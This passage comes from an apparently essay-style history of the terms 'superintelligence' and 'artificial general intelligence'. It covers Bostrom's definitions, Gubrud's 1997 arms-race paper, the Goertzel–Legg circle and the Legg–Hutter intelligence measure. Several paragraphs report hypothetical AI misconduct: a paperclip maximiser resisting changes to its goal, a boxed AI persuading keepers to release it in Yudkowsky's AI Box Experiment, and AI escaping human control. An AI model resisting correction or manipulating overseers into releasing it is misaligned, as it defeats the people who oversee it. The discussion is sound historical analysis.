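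That is difficult to check because subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, and publishing them now would require permission from everyone who took part. Muehlhauser wrote that the public archive begins in 1998. The programmer Wei Dai commented below the article that it also contains messages from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser replied that he had probably got the year wrong. Either way, the first years are missing, so nobody can tell from the public record who first wrote "superintelligence" on the list or what they meant by it.

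On 4 August 1998, Bostrom posted a draft answer to the question "What is superintelligence?" to the list (Bostrom 1998, *FAQ*). He defined the word, explained why many transhumanists expected superintelligence in the first half of the 21st century, and asked how people could make its arrival beneficial. He thought this would take economists, philosophers, politicians and science-fiction writers as well as computer scientists. He also repeated Good's line about the last invention humans need to make, but left out Good's condition that the machine be docile.

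Bostrom added that transhumanists "tend to want to grow into and become superintelligences themselves". They might do this by gradually improving their brains with drugs, wearable computers and eventually implants, or by "uploading", which means scanning a brain in detail and running it as a program. Good had imagined people consulting an ultraintelligent machine as an oracle, but readers of the list might also hope to become superintelligences. A definition that mentioned only machines would have excluded their plans.

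### Four wordings of one definition

Bostrom worded his definition at least four times in six years. The first of these wordings is in version 1.1 of a paper on when superhuman AI will arrive (Bostrom 1997). The second is in the FAQ of August 1998, and the third is in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998), the October revision of the 1997 paper. The fourth is in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003).

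| Date | Text | Compared with the best human brains | Consciousness | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 1997 | Version 1.1 of the paper | "much smarter" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 4 August 1998 | FAQ on the Extropian list | "greatly outperforms" | Left open | Not mentioned |
| 25 October 1998 | Revised paper | "much smarter" | Left open | Excluded |
| 2003 | Ethics paper | "vastly outperforms" | Not part of the definition | Excluded |

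The core of Bostrom's definition hardly changed across the four texts. In the revised paper, he defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". In all four texts he gave scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills as examples of such fields, and said that the definition leaves open how the superintelligence is built. It might be a digital computer, a set of networked computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue. The FAQ also lists a human brain with extra circuitry.

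Like Good, Bostrom compared the machine with the best people. But Good required it to surpass them in every intellectual activity, while Bostrom's "practically every field" allows a few exceptions. A machine that wrote mediocre poetry could therefore meet Bostrom's definition but not Good's. Bostrom also named social skills and wisdom, so brilliance at science and mathematics is not enough. He did not say how much smarter the machine must be to count as "much smarter", or who should judge.

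Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence is conscious, so a program that understands nothing could meet his definition. He therefore avoided Searle's objection, as Chalmers later did.

Bostrom's definition excludes companies and the scientific community. Both can do things that no individual can, so if they counted, one could argue that superintelligence has existed for centuries. Bostrom excluded them because they are not intellects and because they are worse than a single person in many fields. For example, he noted that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

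The example supports the rule only weakly, because a slow reply is a matter of speed and a company can appoint someone to answer the phone. In 2003, Bostrom gave a better reason, that such groups are "not sufficiently integrated to count as 'intellects'". He did not say how much integration is enough, although his definition allows networked computers, which can be loosely or tightly connected. Good met the same difficulty in 1962, when he called it a matter of definition whether linked machines are one machine or several. Vinge's second route, a network that wakes up together with its users, might or might not be integrated enough to meet Bostrom's definition.

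Excluding the scientific community also means that a superintelligence has to be much better at research than the best scientist, but not better than all scientists together. Bostrom acknowledged this in 2003, when he wrote that it would be better at research than any human and "possibly better even than all humans taken together". The objection about the thousand engineers, raised against Good's argument, therefore applies here too.

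The vocabulary was still unsettled in these years. In version 1.1, Bostrom also used "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". The abstract of *When machines outsmart humans* (Bostrom, 2003) uses "greater-than-human-level artificial intelligence". In a 2008 postscript to the older paper, he also wrote about research on "artificial general intelligence (AGI)".

### Faster or better

The FAQ adopted Vinge's two kinds of superhumanity and renamed them. Bostrom called a human-like mind that runs at a higher speed "weak superintelligence". For example, an upload that runs a thousand times faster than a biological brain could do almost three years' thinking in a day. "Strong superintelligence" is both faster and better in quality. Bostrom repeated Vinge's example of the dog, but more cautiously. He wrote that "some people think" there could be minds that no human brain could match at any speed,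 and that the distinction between weak and strong superintelligence might not be clear-cut.

Weak superintelligence may not satisfy Bostrom's own definition. If the upload is a copy of an average person, it might outperform the best living mathematician after a thousand years of subjective study, or it might still lack the talent. The FAQ says that a superintelligence "greatly outperforms" the best brains, and a mind can outperform another simply by working faster. The paper says that it is "much smarter", which is harder to say of a mind with ordinary abilities and more time.

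This affects the paper's forecast of superintelligence. Bostrom estimated the human brain's computing power at roughly 100 quadrillion operations a second by multiplying about 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. The roboticist Hans Moravec had started from the retina, whose function engineers could already reproduce, and got a figure a thousandth as large. Bostrom expected the largest computers to pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Both figures are estimates for a human-level machine, so the forecast of superintelligence needs another step.

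Bostrom thought that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would be short. AIs would help to build better AIs, as Good had said, and research funding would rise sharply. Once one AI had mastered a field, others might be able to load its program and start at the same level. Even if nobody improved the software, processors would keep getting faster. If their speed doubled every 18 months, a human-level AI would think about a thousand times faster after 15 years.

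The argument from faster processors requires the fewest assumptions, but as Bostrom said, it leads only to weak superintelligence. Strong superintelligence requires better software or a better architecture. Copying skills could give a machine the abilities of many specialists, but could not take it beyond the best specialist in any field. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom wrote that an upload on a fast computer would be weakly superintelligent, and that someone might then be able to improve its architecture until it was strongly superintelligent.

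### Yudkowsky and the ethics paper of 2003

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the list's younger members, wanted to build such a mind. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which took its name from Vinge's term. He called the program he had in mind a "seed AI". It would understand its own design well enough to improve it, and then use each improvement to find the next.

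A seed AI only has to be good at improving itself at the start, and can be below human level in most other fields. It is therefore closer to the machine Good described in 1959, which was "good enough" to design a better one, than to the ultraintelligent machine he defined in 1965. If each improvement brings a smaller gain than the last, the program could still get stuck far below human level.

Yudkowsky also wrote about how to make the result safe, under the name "Friendly AI", and Bostrom drew on this in the ethics paper. Bostrom had earlier used the definition to ask when superintelligence would come. By 2003, he was using it to ask what goals designers should give a superintelligence. He answered that its top goal should be "friendliness", and he cited Yudkowsky for the term.

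Bostrom began the paper by ruling out Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten Kasparov at chess in 1997, as a superintelligence. It was good at only one thing, and in his view not vastly better than the best humans even at that. Chess programs have since become vastly better than any human, but they still don't meet his definition because they are good only at chess. Bostrom did allow that "domain-specific 'superintelligences'" were worth exploring, with the word in quotation marks, and on the next page he wrote of "specialized superintelligences" without them. These phrases give some support to people who call chess programs superintelligent today.

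Bostrom then warned against assuming that a superintelligence would resemble a person. It might have the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. It would also resist attempts to change this goal, because it could foresee that it would make fewer paperclips if it wanted something else. He limited this last argument to minds with one clearly identified top goal, which humans may not have.

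The paperclip maker fits awkwardly with a definition that requires "general wisdom", since many people would not call anyone who destroyed the Earth for paperclips wise. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be better than humans at answering moral questions, as far as reasoning can answer them. But he also thought its designers would decide its original motivations, so it could know what is right and not care. "Wisdom" in his definition must then mean good judgement about facts and consequences, whether or not its aims are good. He did not say so in the definition, and a reader who takes the word in its everyday sense will expect a superintelligence to be safer than he thought it was.

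The paper also returned to confinement. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence on an isolated computer might persuade its keepers to release it, and mentioned "preliminary experimental evidence" from Yudkowsky's "AI Box Experiment". Yudkowsky played the machine in a typed conversation with a volunteer, who agreed to let him out. The experiment shows that a person playing the machine can sometimes persuade another person to release it. Yudkowsky did not publish the conversation, so others cannot judge whether a machine would succeed for the same reasons.

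### The argument from origins

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres treated the history of this circle as a reason to reject its goal. They set out to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres coined it while Torres was editing a series of articles on eugenics in the twenty-first century, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

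Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while developers talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. They conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible, instead of a "presumably all-knowing system such as AGI".

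Part of the history is easy to confirm. Bostrom posted his definition to the Extropian list and wrote there that transhumanists hoped to become superintelligences. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a prominent member of Britain's Eugenics Society. But a shared history does not show that people hold the same prejudices today, which would require evidence about current developers. Globaia, which has published a simplified version of the paper's definitions, notes that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies. This is compatible with Gebru and Torres's claim about what drives the race to build AGI, but it makes it harder to infer what any particular developer believes.

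Defenders of these movements have objected. The title of one reply, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, likens the critique to a conspiracy theory. When the reply was discussed on a forum for effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, one participant agreed that Gebru and Torres sometimes say things about the movement that are "false or misleading". But the same person conceded that some of the movement's best moral theories seem to justify atrocities in imagined cases, and thought it more worthwhile to work on that problem.

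A more general reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true, and philosophers call assuming otherwise the genetic fallacy. Machines might surpass human thought even if eugenicists had been the first to say they could. The reply is correct, but it misses most of the argument, because Gebru and Torres object to a goal, not a prediction, and a goal's origin can be a reason to ask whom it serves. Their practical recommendation, however, does not depend on the history. If engineers can test a system built for a defined task more thoroughly than one that is supposed to do everything, that is a reason to prefer the system with the defined task.

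Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* shares the suspicion that talk of superintelligence is a "strategy for power", but traces it to the 1950s and the RAND Corporation, where American strategists planned for nuclear war. Good's 1962 chapter gives some support to both accounts, since it includes rival American and Russian machines as well as specially bred geniuses.

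## Mark Gubrud's artificial general intelligence, 1997

In 1997, the year Bostrom drafted his definition of superintelligence, Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on the future of war. Nobody seems to have reported an earlier use. Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, prepared the paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He called it a poster in the abstract and a draft for a talk in the full text.

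Gubrud's main subject was the "assembler", a machine of molecular size that Eric Drexler had proposed in the 1980s. Assemblers would build products from the molecules up, including copies of themselves. Artificial intelligence was a secondary subject. Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" four times, beginning in the abstract, but did not define it until more than three-quarters of the way through the paper, under the heading "Artificial intelligence as a factor". He never shortened it to "AGI".

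### Why automated factories would reward striking first

American military planners of the mid-1990s expected better technology to keep the United States ahead of any rival. Gubrud thought they were assuming that rivals would not advance too. Universities and companies in many countries were working towards assemblers, so he doubted that any one country would gain a decisive lead. He therefore asked what would happen between rivals of roughly equal strength.

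In Cold War theory, an arms race is stable if neither side gains much by surging ahead, because the other will match the effort, and a crisis is stable if neither side gains much by moving first. Gubrud argued that a confrontation between countries with assemblers would fail both tests.

The arms race would be unstable because assemblers can copy themselves. In a mature system, a set of them might do so in as little as fifteen minutes. A country would let its assemblers multiply, use them to make production machinery, and use the machinery to make weapons, perhaps all within a day. At that rate of copying, the number of assemblers would double every fifteen minutes, so a country that started half an hour after its rival would be outnumbered four to one, and one that started an hour late would be outnumbered sixteen to one. Gubrud thought that an advantage of a few to one might be enough to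 guarantee the success of a surprise attack, so no country could safely wait to see whether a rival had begun.

A crisis would be unstable because the two sides' weapons would mingle in places that nobody owns, such as the oceans and the space near Earth. As the number of weapons grew, each would be closer to the nearest enemy weapon, so a strike would take less time. A side that attacked everywhere at once could do great damage before any warning spread, because no signal travels faster than light.

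Nuclear weapons might still deter both sides. Gubrud thought that deep shelters and huge numbers of interceptors could weaken this deterrent, but he pointed out that the new factories could make millions of warheads. He concluded that the threat of nuclear war ought to prevent an attack, but doubted that commanders would stay calm in a confrontation on such a scale.

Artificial intelligence would make all this faster by removing people from the process. Gubrud also claimed that it could lead to "essentially the same dilemmas" even if assemblers never worked. In his view, people had limited the pace of weapons development in the Cold War because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. Without people, a factory can in principle build another like itself, and an army can go to war "without delay or resistance".

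The version without assemblers is weaker. Gubrud conceded that ordinary automated factories would copy themselves much more slowly. If a generation takes a year and a country discovers its rival's buildup after a month, the rival is only about 6 per cent ahead, which would hardly tempt it to attack. Both countries would still have a reason to race, but they would also have months to inspect each other's factories and negotiate. How similar the dilemmas are depends on how quickly the factories can multiply, which Gubrud did not estimate for factories without assemblers.

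### What the definition requires

Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge. The systems also had to be usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed".

The condition about complexity and speed describes the machinery and is a poor guide to what a machine can do, since a very complex machine may do a job worse than a simple one. Gubrud probably included it because he expected AI to come from growing computer power. He cited Moravec's projection that computers would match the brain at equal cost within a few decades, and noted that electronic components already sent signals a million times faster than neurons. The condition also let Gubrud write "the human brain" without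 saying whose, because one healthy adult's brain is about as complex as another's. Good and Bostrom had to say which people they were comparing machines with.

The condition about knowledge rules out expert systems, whose rules come from their builders and cover one subject. Gubrud's systems must be able to learn general knowledge, though he did not say how much they must know.

The condition about industrial and military operations matters most to his argument. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. For any one job this is a much lower standard than Good's or Bostrom's, because a machine that manages a mine as well as an ordinary manager is usable. But the machines must cover almost every job. If they could do 99 of the 100 jobs in an arms factory and the last one still required a trained person, a country could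 open new factories only as fast as it trained people for that job, and the doubling that made the arms race so dangerous would stop.

Outside work and war, the definition requires nothing. A machine that could neither write a poem nor comfort a child could satisfy it.

Gubrud added that designers could model such systems on the human brain but did not have to. The systems also did not have to be "conscious", a word he put in quotation marks, or have any other competence "not strictly relevant to their application". He treated consciousness as one more ability that a job may or may not require. If Searle objected that a machine planning a battle understands nothing about war, Gubrud could agree and keep his argument, because the battle would still take place.

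This exemption fits poorly with the word "general". If a system that runs a mine needs only the abilities that mining requires, a collection of specialised programs could replace the whole workforce without any of them being general. Only the condition about general knowledge excludes such a collection. Gubrud may have meant a single kind of system that people could adapt to any job, leaving out whatever the job did not need. He didn't settle the point, and his argument didn't require him to, because the factory would run without people either way.

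Gubrud did not say who would decide whether a system passes his test, but the test is easier to apply than most. An inspector could visit the mine, the factory and the military headquarters and see whether any people were still doing the thinking. It would be harder to judge cases where people stayed on for other reasons, such as a law requiring a human officer to approve each attack.

### Beyond human level

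Gubrud's phrase "rival or surpass" covers both human-level and superhuman machines, and he thought the difference would not last. A computer that reasoned like a person would also work without breaks or distraction, and would have direct access to databases, fast calculation and robotic workshops for testing its designs. People could copy it without giving each copy twenty years of education. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability", he wrote. He also expected real systems to develop in unfamiliar forms and bypass human equivalence. A machine that did every job only adequately would meet Gubrud's definition of artificial general intelligence but not Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

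Gubrud knew the argument for an intelligence explosion and cited Vinge for the "technological singularity". He wrote that AI systems might improve themselves until humans could no longer understand them, and he reported the view that they would inevitably escape human control. He found this frightening, but he was more frightened by the prospect of such technology "committed to warfare and divided against itself".

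The arms-race argument assumes that machines will obey orders more reliably than soldiers do, while the fear of losing control is that they will stop obeying. Gubrud's definition fits both kinds of machine, because it requires ability but not obedience. He did not consider that a government worried about disobedient machines might hesitate to put them in charge of its weapons, which would slow the race he predicted.

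Gubrud used his argument to recommend arms control. The first new step he proposed was a global treaty against placing or testing weapons in orbit and against aiming ground-based weapons at objects in space. He also wanted nuclear disarmament to continue and countries to let one another monitor their territory for large-scale arms production. Eventually, he thought, they would need a single international security system. He defined artificial general intelligence to show what countries would have to restrain, whereas Good had defined his machine partly to justify an enormous expense.

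### Why he needed the phrase

Gubrud later told WIRED that he had wanted to distinguish artificial general intelligence from expert systems, which people then associated with "AI". He did not mention expert systems in the paper's main text, but his explanation fits what he wrote. He observed that computers already replaced brains "in many lines of work", and that the one thing still missing from predictions of mass unemployment and robot soldiers was "a general replacement for the human brain".

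Gubrud used the new phrase inconsistently. In the abstract, he wrote "artificial general intelligence" in one paragraph and "advanced artificial intelligence" in the next, apparently for the same thing. In the full paper, he also wrote "humanoid artificial intelligence" and "human-equivalent AI". A reader in 1997 could easily have taken "artificial general intelligence" for a passing description rather than a new term.

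### First use and origin

Hardly anyone in AI noticed Gubrud's paper, which came from a nanotechnology conference. Around 2002 a group of researchers chose the same phrase independently. Shane Legg proposed it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who used it as the title of a book. In a podcast interview, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg recalled that none of them knew of Gubrud's paper.

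Goertzel has given two accounts of how he learned of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, a blog post of August 2011, he wrote that someone had pointed it out to him a few years after 2002, and that he and Gubrud did not meet until an AGI conference around 2010, although Gubrud worked near Goertzel's home in Maryland. In a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he recalled that Gubrud himself had approached him after the book appeared and told him about the 1997 essay. In both accounts, Goertzel accepts Gubrud's claim to have used the phrase first, even though this meant his own circle lost the credit.

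Reference works disagree about when the term *artificial general intelligence* first appeared. Wiktionary describes it as "used as early as 1997, by Mark Gubrud", while Dictionary.com dates the first record to 2005–10. The later date fits the publication of Goertzel's book, but Gubrud's paper shows that the term is older. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) credits Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss with coining the term in 2002.

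Gubrud certainly used the phrase in 1997, since it appears in both the abstract and the full paper. It is less certain that he was the first, because a single older document would disprove it. In 2011 Goertzel asked his readers to tell him of any earlier use, and in the later interview he joked that some Russian would turn out to have published the term in 1953. WIRED did not report an earlier use either. But the phrase is easy to invent, because psychologists had long used "general intelligence" for what IQ tests are meant to measure, and anyone could have put "artificial" in front of it. A search for the initials could also miss an earlier use, because the writer might have spelled the phrase out every time, as Gubrud did.

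Gubrud has a strong claim to have originated the present term, if that means being the first known to use it in roughly the present sense. His claim is much better than the 1822 writer's claim to "superintelligence", because that writer meant God, while Gubrud meant a machine and defined it. In the podcast, Legg said that Gubrud's definition was close in flavour to his own, which requires a machine to do at least the cognitive things that people can typically do. But the two definitions cover different abilities. A machine could meet Legg's without being able to plan a battle, since most people cannot, and could meet Gubrud's while failing at ordinary mental tasks that have no use in industry or war.

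The term originated with the group of 2002, in the sense that later users got it from them. People would probably say "AGI" today even if Gubrud had never written his paper. The evidence is the group's own testimony, which is not conclusive, because people can forget where they first saw a phrase. Goertzel had contacts among transhumanists, who followed the ideas of Drexler and Vinge that Gubrud was writing about. Someone in the group could have come across the paper and forgotten it, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

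## Goertzel, Legg and the research community that called itself AGI

The people who spread the term "artificial general intelligence" found it around 2002, while looking for a book title. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with a doctorate in mathematics, and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of chapters by researchers who wanted to build machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. The book's working title was "Real AI", Goertzel's private name for the subject.

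Goertzel explained his motives in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2013). He wanted to encourage ambitious work in general, but "a main goal" was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers for his own projects. A title like "Real AI" would not have helped, because it implied that other AI researchers were working on something fake, and Goertzel conceded that narrow AI is also real in its own sense.

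Kurzweil's "strong AI" already meant nearly what Goertzel wanted to say, but Goertzel rejected it for two reasons. Its natural opposite is "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built existing systems such as Deep Blue, a strong chess player. Philosophers were also using the phrase for the claim about minds that Searle had attacked in 1980. The phrase seems to have confused people easily, since Goertzel described that claim as Searle's own hypothesis, though Searle had named it in order to reject it.

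Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Pei Wang, another researcher, preferred "general artificial intelligence", which follows the Chinese word order, but Goertzel recalled in a podcast interview that the others expected Americans to read "GAI" as "gay". Goertzel thought Legg's phrase lacked the pizazz of "artificial life", but chose it because nobody sent him a better one. The phrase contained the familiar "AI" and echoed the "general intelligence" of IQ testing.

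### Who proposed the name, and when

In 2011 and 2013, Goertzel credited Legg alone with proposing the term. In the later podcast interview, he said it had been either Legg or Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who was then starting his own AI company. He guessed that both might think they had invented the term.

Voss told Intel in an interview that he, Goertzel and Legg tried out different ideas and decided on the title together. *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019), a summary of Voss's 2017 blog post, also says the three of them chose it. *Peter Voss*, a biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's futurist website, instead dates the choice to 2001 and credits Voss and unnamed "fellow AI luminaries".

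These accounts are mostly compatible. Legg could have proposed the phrase and Voss could have been one of the people who argued for it, since Goertzel remembered both of them mentioning the link with IQ tests. Legg has the better claim to proposing it, because Goertzel named him without hesitation in two earlier accounts and Voss himself claimed only a joint decision when he spoke to Intel. The year 2001 is probably wrong, because Goertzel gives "2002 or so" and Voss told Intel that the book was written in 2002. The emails would settle both questions, but nobody seems to have published them.

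Sources also disagree about the book's date. Goertzel wrote in 2011 that Springer had published it in 2005, while most other writers, including IBM in an introduction to AGI, give 2007. The best evidence is the reference list of *Universal Intelligence* (2007), a paper by Legg and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter. It cites two chapters of the book, dating Voss's to 2005 without page numbers and Hutter's to 2007 with page numbers. Most likely, contributors expected the book in 2005 and the publisher brought it out late, so 2007 is the better date. But *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI: A Very Short History* (2024) is wrong to date the coining of the term to 2007 as well, because Goertzel had already held a workshop under that name in 2006.

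Goertzel first met Gubrud in 2009, although one of his accounts gives the year as 2010. He said they met at the second AGI conference, and the conferences were held annually from 2008. In 2013 he correctly named the 2009 conference.

### A workshop, a conference and a journal

Goertzel made little effort to build a community until 2005, when he began working with Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main aim was human immortality. Goertzel had persuaded him that AGI could solve the biological problems of extending life. Klein had little success raising money from investors, so the two decided to make the field better known first. In 2006 they held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland. Admission was free, and the organisers, mostly Klein, paid the costs out of their own limited funds.

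At the workshop, Goertzel realised how many AI researchers had ambitions of this kind, and even research projects, but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. The first full conference followed in 2008 at the University of Memphis. Goertzel also published an article on AGI in *AI Magazine*, the field's mainstream periodical, with co-authors from companies such as IBM. Wang ran the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, which grew slowly. Muehlhauser remarked in 2013 that it had been quiet for most of its history, and Goertzel replied that Wang had put quality before quantity. The journal was still not in the citation index that many universities used to decide which publications counted.

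Goertzel kept the conferences neutral about method. He thought earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to one approach, as Newell and Simon had tied general intelligent action to symbols. The conferences attracted Selmer Bringsjord, who worked with formal logic, Paul Rosenbloom, who had worked with founders of the field, and Hutter, who worked on the mathematics of prediction. A loosely defined name suited such a mixed group, since a precise definition would have excluded some of its members.

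Nearly all of this history comes from Goertzel, who had an interest in judging his own efforts favorably. He believed they had a serious impact, but admitted that nobody can know how the field would have developed without them.

### Legg's thesis

Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, which the University of Lugano accepted in June 2008, is independent evidence that the subject was disreputable. Legg (2008) called his title "deliberately provocative". He wrote that the topic was "almost taboo" among researchers, who assured the public that the most intelligent computer in the world was perhaps as smart as an ant on a good day. He noted that small conferences on "Artificial General Intelligence" had appeared, but that such ideas were "at the fringe" for the time being.

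Legg traced the taboo to broken promises. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. When progress was much slower, funding agencies made cuts, and some researchers stopped calling their work "artificial intelligence" to stress that it was practical and limited.

Legg used the term "AGI" in his thesis, but as other people's label. In the preface he wrote of a community interested in "so called artificial general intelligence (AGI)", and in the last chapter he named its conferences. For his own subject he wrote "universal artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence". The story that he kept "AGI" out of the thesis because it was too controversial is therefore wrong. He may have avoided applying it to his own work for that reason, but his title, *Machine Super Intelligence*, also risked controversy.

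Legg wrote in his thesis that a super intelligent machine would "by definition" be able to achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments. Unlike Bostrom's earlier definition of superintelligence, this wording does not compare the machine with the best human brains. Legg argued separately that machines could surpass brains, partly because their signals travel faster and partly because a stationary machine can be far larger than a brain and use far more power than a brain's 25 watts. He also quoted Good's argument for an intelligence explosion but, like Chalmers two years later, ended the quotation just before Good's condition that the machine be docile.

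### What "general" meant

In the 2007 book, Goertzel and Pennachin defined AGI, "loosely speaking", as AI systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems in different contexts. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a later volume, Wang and Goertzel described AGI as research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability that is not limited to a narrow set of problems and includes the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas.

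An expert system meets neither definition because it can't go beyond the subject its builders gave it. The requirement of self-understanding is unusual, and Gubrud's mine-running machine might not have met it. Neither definition mentions people, so neither sets a human standard, although the editors of the 2007 book were looking for work on abilities at the human level and beyond.

AGI was less closely connected to IQ tests than its name suggests. In psychology, general intelligence, or *g*, refers to the statistical finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A short test can therefore reveal a good deal about a person. But Legg and Hutter pointed out that a program could consist of separate routines for number sequences, patterns of shapes and verbal analogies. It might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. A fixed set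 of questions is a poor test of whether a machine is general, because a general machine needs to be good at tasks its designers did not foresee.

Goertzel conceded that "general" was a problematic word, because no real intelligence is totally general. Every real system handles some kinds of problems better than others. Most people, for example, can recognise a friend's face at once but cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. But he argued that some systems are more general than others, and in a paper for the 2010 conference he gave a formal definition that separated a system's generality from its degree of intelligence.

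This answer works if "general" is a comparative word like "tall", since a person can be tall without being infinitely tall. But calling someone tall requires a rough threshold, and Goertzel's answer gives none for AGI, so two people could agree on everything a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

The people in the email discussion disagreed about what intelligence is. Wang had defined it in 1995 as the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter thought a definition should not include limits on resources. They imagined a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person, and argued that nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. A machine with unlimited memory and time could be the most intelligent machine possible under Legg and Hutter's definition, but it would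 not count as intelligent under Wang's, however well it performed.

### The Legg and Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any machine or animal, and began by collecting existing ones from psychologists and AI researchers. They summed up what these had in common in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into an equation for what they called universal intelligence. They had published an eight-page version, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, in 2006, and the 2007 paper gives the full argument.

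In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. It then sees the coins and gets a dollar if it was right and nothing if wrong. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The agent learns the goal from the rewards, much as a dog learns from treats which trick its owner wants, so it does not need to understand language.

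The universal intelligence of an agent is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allowed only environments in which total reward never exceeds 1, so V is always between 0 and 1.
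- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on a particular idealised computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) is an instruction to add up the results for all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these.
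- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Legg and Hutter limited the total reward in each environment to 1, so the environment's reward schedule determines how much early rewards count compared with late ones. This weighting can change which agent scores higher. Suppose there is no limit, and one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another earns only 0.2 a round for 80 rounds as it explores, and 1.0 a round after that. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000.

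The weights are necessary because counting infinitely many environments equally would not give a meaningful finite total. Legg and Hutter chose to favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests reward people for following this principle. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. The test-setter marks 58 as wrong because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated. An agent that assumes simple rules will do well in simple environments, which count for most of the score.

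Suppose the equation covers only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two. A generalist earns 0.6 in each.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
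| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Score Υ** | | **0.5** | **0.525** |

The generalist wins narrowly. If it collected 0.55 in each environment, it would score about 0.48 and lose. A third agent that was perfect in the two harder environments and useless in the simplest would score 0.375, less than the specialist, even though it had mastered twice as many environments. So the measure does not simply count how many things an agent can do.

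Describing chess takes a much longer program than describing these toy environments, so chess has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue earns little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter concluded that Deep Blue would score below a very simple learning program. The learning program keeps a table of which rewards have followed which actions, then takes the most promising action 90 per cent of the time and a random one 10 per cent of the time. It would lose every serious game of chess, but it can pick up some pattern in most environments.

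In 2006 Goertzel defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". Legg and Hutter's measure has a different emphasis, because it gives complex environments the least weight. They presumed that Goertzel saw no serious conflict, since he had claimed that a system he was developing could, with enough resources, do arbitrarily well by the standard from which they had derived their measure.

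### Objections to the weights

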